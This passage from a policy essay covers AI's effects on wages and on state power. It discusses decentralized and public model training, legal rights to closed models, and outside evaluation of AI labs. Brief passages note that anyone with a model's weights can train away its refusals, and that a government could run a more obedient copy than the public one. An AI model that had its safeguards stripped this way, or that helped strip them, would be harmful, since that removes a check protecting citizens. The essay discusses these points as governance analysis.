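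His best argument is that compute will always be limited. If a chip can help invent a valuable drug, nobody should waste it on bookkeeping, even if it keeps books better than any person. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is a good reason to expect some work for people. But it doesn't guarantee good pay. Where an AI can do a job, an employer won't pay a person more than the AI would cost:

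highest hourly wage = price of a chip-hour × chip-hours needed to do an hour of human work

Suppose an AI needs 0.4 chip-hours to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour. If chips are so scarce that one rents for $50 an hour, the bookkeeper can earn up to $20 an hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the price Hyperstack charged for an H100, the bookkeeper can earn at most 80 cents. Zuckerberg's argument about jobs is therefore strongest when compute is expensive, which would make his plan to give everyone a powerful agent harder to carry out. Cheap AI would lower the price of many things people buy, but food and housing also need land and energy, and AI companies would bid for both.

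People may keep some advantages over AI that more compute can't overcome. Much of what experienced workers know was never written down, so no model could learn it from text. *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) discusses this barrier. Some customers will also pay for a waiter or musician because the person is human, much as they pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy.

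How much these advantages help depends on how many tasks AI remains unable to do. Drago and Laine use simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, as do Kulveit and colleagues. In these simulations, if AI eventually takes over every task, wages rise for a while and then collapse even before automation is complete. If there are some tasks AI can never do, wages fall sharply but later recover. Rising wages in the early years would therefore not prove that workers were safe.

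Having a job also doesn't necessarily give people leverage. If all the toy designers in a country went on strike, the government could wait them out. It would still have some reason to care about them because they pay taxes, but less than if it depended on them to run the power stations or guard the palace.

### Does owning a model pay?

Another hope is that people will earn money as owners when they can no longer earn it as workers. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, first with tools that make people more productive and later with AI that serves each user's interests and gives everyone some control in the economy. Drago co-founded a company to build such models, and the company has since joined the AI developer Thinking Machines, according to MATS's *Luke Drago*.

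Open weights make it easy to own a model but hard to profit from it. If only one person has a model that can do a company's accounts for $5 worth of computing, that person could charge $300. Once a million people have the same model, they undercut each other until the price is close to $5, and most of that goes to whoever supplies the chips and electricity. Customers benefit from cheap accounts, but the model's owner earns very little.

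A rough calculation for a home computer gives a similar result. On a top graphics card, Muse Glimmer writes 75 tokens per second without a companion model, or about 2.4 billion a year if it runs nonstop. If the owner could sell them for 50 cents per million, they would bring in about $1,180. Electricity for a 575-watt card would cost about $860 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving roughly $320 a year. At that rate, the owner would need about 16 years to recover the cost of the card alone, at September's price of about $5,000. Serving many customers at once would earn the owner considerably more, but commercial hosts can do that too, usually with better hardware and cheaper power.

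People can still earn money by adding something their competitors lack. An electrician who uses an open model to write quotes and find faults also sells skill, a license and a local reputation. As long as AI can't do the wiring, the model makes the electrician more productive. This is the strongest version of Zuckerberg's case for small businesses, but most of the income comes from the electrician's own work, so it would be at risk if AI could do that work too.

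If human work loses most of its value, income will go to people who own scarce things, such as chips, land, power plants and shares in successful companies. Few people own enough of these to live on. Spreading ownership would help, but property depends on a state that respects it. A government that doesn't need its people could confiscate their shares more easily than it could replace a striking workforce today. Owners without leverage would have to rely on the courts and on police who obey them.

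### American workers in late 2026

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, the effects should show up in wages, employment and productivity. One striking American figure is the labor share, the part of the value of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that it fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. It was 53.7 percent a quarter earlier and 63.9 percent in early 2000. Corporate profits rose 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

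The decline began more than twenty years before ChatGPT. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that labor's share of national income had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). AI may be responsible for some of the recent drop, but we can't tell how much from the overall share.

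Workers' share is lower still when measured against gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites a Commerce Department figure of 49.6 percent for pay and benefits. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two series divide pay by different totals, so the three-point gap between them doesn't show a fall in one quarter.

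The evidence from jobs is less dramatic. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government lowered its count for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring with high interest rates and inflation. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff before they fire anyone, so a stall in hiring fits their account and an ordinary slowdown equally well.

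Productivity growth is harder to reconcile with mass replacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that rate is close to the average since the 1940s. If machines were doing the work of millions of people who had left their jobs, output per hour should be growing much faster.

So American workers are receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces, but employers still need nearly all of them, which leaves their ability to refuse mostly intact, at least for now. Wages may not be the best early warning, because a government could automate its police long before employers automated their workers' jobs.

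### How much coercion machines already do

States can already use software to punish people without sending an officer. In China, booking systems block people from buying plane tickets if a court has listed them for ignoring its judgments. In Australia, the welfare agency spent several years calculating debts automatically from averaged tax records, and the program, known as Robodebt, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. At least one employee warned senior managers that the method was wrong, but the agency kept sending letters until legal challenges ended the program in 2019. Previously, an official had to check a case before the agency demanded payment, and could decline to pursue it.

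Machines do much less of the physical work. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives, but an officer steered it. By 2025, small drones were causing most casualties in Ukraine, by many estimates. Some could follow a target on their own at the end of a flight, but most still had a human pilot, and both armies kept recruiting large numbers of soldiers. Arresting someone in a crowded apartment and guarding a prison are harder to automate than flying into a vehicle. Drago and Laine also expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work.

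Governments will therefore probably automate their clerks and analysts before their soldiers. These workers are an easily overlooked check on power. They know what the government is doing, and some of them tell reporters, as Edward Snowden did. A model doing the same work would be unlikely to leak information unless somebody had designed it to.

As machines take over more of this work, rulers will need the cooperation of the people who make and run them. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, the refusal came from a company rather than from soldiers. A developer could also train a model to reject plainly illegal orders, whoever gave them, but a government that had the weights could remove that training.

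## Spreading computing power and control

If power over AI depends less on model weights than on chips and the people who control them, citizens need a share of both the chips and the control. The 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, divided equally among 8 billion people, would give each person only about 3.6 minutes on one chip per day, worth about $44 a year at Hyperstack's price. People would gain far more by pooling their shares. Those of Switzerland's nine million people would add up to about 22,500 chips, enough to repeat Kimi K2's training run in about four days.

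### Training over the internet

One way to pool chips is to leave them where they are and connect them. The obstacle is slow connections. In ordinary large-scale training, many machines hold copies of the same model and work on different text. After each step they combine their corrections to the weights, so that the copies stay identical. Data centers do this over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters:

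time per exchange ≈ 2 × parameters × 32 bits ÷ connection speed

Each exchange would take about eight days, and the training run needed about 235,000 of them, so it would last some 5,000 years.

Newer methods send much less data. With DiLoCo, machines can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with little loss of model quality. Machines can also send only the largest corrections, rounded to a few bits, and save the rest for later. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined both ideas to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. The machines exchanged corrections every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which reduced traffic by a factor of about 4,400. They typically computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results.

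Gaming computers can help train a model if each one handles only some of its layers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Agora* to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. They used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and reached 63 percent of a data center's efficiency. Machines left the network 607 times without stopping the run.

Covenant-72B was the largest model trained this way as of March 2026. It scored 67.1 percent on a widely used knowledge test, slightly above Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6 percent. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4.

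The compute behind such projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, scattered networks would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they can find enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but only a twenty-fifth of what was used to train Grok 4. Methods that save bandwidth waste some compute, and the waste grows with the number of machines.

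The networks depend more on central control than they appear to. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, so almost no household could take part. Lidin and colleagues coordinated the work through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency. A month after announcing the model, its developer left Bittensor and accused a co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network and punishing the company, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied being able to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. In Agora, a single program controls which machines may join, so a court order to its operator could probably stop a training run.

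Agora also keeps any one participant from holding all the weights, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops ways to stop participants from ever assembling the full set. This would help with Dean Ball's worry about who will pay for new models, because contributors could charge for a model that outsiders can't copy. But someone excluded from the network after a dispute would lose access to the model, just as a customer of a closed model would.

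Volunteers can improve an existing open model more easily than they can train a new one. In one type of post-training, machines generate many trial answers and software scores them. A machine can keep working even if its copy of the model is a few steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to retrain QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Large companies can also use the methods that let volunteers train models together over slow connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could link a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart, into one 10-gigawatt training run. As these methods improve, volunteers may therefore be able to train larger models without getting any closer to the frontier.

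### Public and cooperative AI

Governments and nonprofits can instead put many chips in one place. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer. Alps has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips, about half of what Switzerland would have if the world's supply were divided equally.

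Marin, an American project that began at Stanford University, has only ten full-time staff. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 NVIDIA systems with 72 chips each, for a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Fewer than 800 chips in one place would therefore do over five times as much computation as the whole Covenant-72B run. The project publishes its data recipe, code, intermediate checkpoints and even failed experiments, which most makers of open-weight models keep private.

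The table compares these projects with two figures for frontier training compute. The first is for Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. The second is 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than this, as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there suggests that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

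| Model | Where its chips were | Training operations | Share of Grok 4's | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 330 machines on the internet | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/19,000 | 1/3,900 |
| Covenant-72B | about 17 groups of chips at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 | 1/210 |
| Marin 535B | one donated cluster | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (planned) | 1/185 | 1/37 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/80 | 1/16 |

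Marin and Apertus used about as much compute as Kimi K2, so compute alone doesn't explain why public models trail the best Chinese ones. The gap may come from differences in staff, data, post-training and distillation.

These projects need a patron. Marin got the chips for its current run from the foundation of NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The project previously used chips lent by Google, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). A donor who loses interest can easily prevent the next model, though not take back one already published.

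If the patron is a government, people may come to depend on the state instead of a company. The risk varies with what the government provides. Someone who has downloaded Apertus can keep it even if Switzerland ends the program, whereas a researcher who uses the Alps supercomputer can lose access. A public chatbot would also give the state records of what citizens asked. Public money is therefore safer when it pays for models people can download than when it pays for the only service they can use.

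*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes an alternative to both companies and the state, based on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. Ostrom found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for centuries. In the ones that lasted, users could usually help change the rules, and monitors were accountable to the users. Once someone uses an hour of chip time, nobody else can use it, as with water from an irrigation canal, so a compute cooperative would have to ration its chips and deal with members who take more than they contribute.

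Such a cooperative wouldn't have to train its own model. If ten thousand members each paid about $4.60 a month, they could rent the setup on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3, although they would have to take turns when it was busy. But another of Ostrom's conditions is that the government accepts people's right to organize. A hostile government could close the cooperative as easily as any other host.

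A project spread across several countries is harder for one government to shut down. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities, hopes to do this with Project Tapestry, the shared model that Yann LeCun supports. Getting enough chips is difficult. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A consortium that wanted to avoid both countries would have to use the remaining share, roughly 18 percent, and most of that belongs to owners who have their own plans for it.

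### A right to use closed models

Legislators could also leave the best models with their developers but restrict when a developer may refuse a customer, much as the European Union already does with banks. Since 2016, anyone who lives there legally has had a right to a basic bank account, and a bank that refuses one generally has to give its reasons and explain how to complain. AI companies could have the same duties and also be banned from cutting people off for their political views.

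This is the only one of the four approaches that gives citizens frontier models without a delay. Its weakness is the exceptions. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to a protest, without a court order. A federal judge ruled almost two years later, long after the protest ended, that using those powers was unjustified. A duty on companies alone also wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the government ordered the suspension. To prevent that, a law would have to make officials go to a judge first and limit any order to named users or specific uses.

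Private modes can protect what users tell a model. In 2024, for example, Apple introduced servers designed to delete each request after answering it, and it publishes their software so that outsiders can check this. Like other sealed servers, they protect users' privacy but not their access to the model.

Competition protects people much better from a single AI company than from the government that regulates all the competitors. A customer turned away by Anthropic can buy a model of similar quality from OpenAI or Google. But all three companies are American, so if the US government ordered the whole industry to turn customers away, those customers would be left with only foreign models, most of them Chinese.

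None of this guarantees anyone a large amount of compute. A government could add a free allowance, much as some cities provide some free water, but an equal share would be worth tens of dollars a year per person. That would pay for help with a lease or a tax dispute, but not to run ten thousand agents.

### Limits on the strongest users

Even if citizens can't match a government's compute, the law can restrict how the government uses it. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. But the act exempts military and national security uses, so it leaves out the agencies with the strongest capabilities.

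Officials also find ways around bans. San Francisco and Austin banned their police from using facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in both cities had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. A ban works better if it covers the results as well as the software, so that prosecutors can't use an identification that the police weren't allowed to make.

Companies need outside oversight too, because one with a powerful unreleased model could misuse it or secretly help an official do so. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would track how much AI research the company's models do on their own, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. A secret project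 would be hard to run if outsiders could see how every large group of chips was being used.

The arrangement is voluntary, and the company can limit what the public learns. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether the conclusions depended on the missing parts. That is better than no disclosure, but readers still have to trust METR. A law could guarantee evaluators access and let them take serious concerns to legislators or a court.

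Developers have also discussed limiting their own progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which each company would promise not to train models beyond a certain level of capability until it could understand and monitor them well enough. One suggested measure is how well a model predicts text after pre-training. But this leaves out post-training, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became much more capable. If companies slowed down, open models might catch up, which would help citizens in contests with a state.

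A developer could also train its models to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. Soldiers in many democracies have a similar duty. Such models would restore some of the protection that people lose when software replaces clerks and police officers who could have refused.

A model that followed the law would protect citizens only as well as the law did, though. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of Claude, and much of the surveillance that Anthropic objected to may be lawful, since agencies can buy personal data in bulk. In a dictatorship, a model that obeyed the law might refuse to help the opposition. Developers can use the same training to make a model refuse officials or refuse citizens, as the Chinese models that refuse to help organize peaceful protests show. Outsiders would also have to test the version the government uses, because the military could run a more obedient copy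 on its own network than the one released to the public.

### Replacing open weights or adding to them

| Protection | Who can withdraw it | Effect on the compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | nobody, for copies people already have | none |
| Training over the internet | whoever coordinates or funds the network | very small so far |
| Public or cooperative compute | the government, donors or members | narrows it for those who get time on the chips |
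| Right to use closed models | legislators, or officials who ignore the law | little without a large allowance |
| Limits on powerful users | legislators, or officials who ignore the law | leaves the gap but restricts its use |

Where courts are strong, there is a good case that legal rights could replace open weights. Someone with a secure right to use a frontier model has a better tool than someone running an open model from several months earlier, and doesn't need a $5,000 graphics card. The developer can also correct a closed model or withdraw a dangerous capability. Similarly, most people in countries with sound banks reasonably trust a bank with their savings instead of keeping them at home.

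But a government that turns against its citizens may ignore their right to a closed model along with their other rights. Copies of open weights would survive that. They also help beforehand, because a threat to cut people off is weaker when they can switch to a model only a few months behind. The cooperative with ten thousand members can exist only because Moonshot published K3. Legal limits are just as useful to people who own a model, because no developer can stop a government from using open weights for surveillance.

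The two kinds of protection conflict because anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests. A country could compromise by letting developers keep their strongest models closed, under outside supervision, while they publish slightly older ones. Officials would still face refusals from the closed models, but they could use the open ones for work those models can already do, such as describing camera footage.
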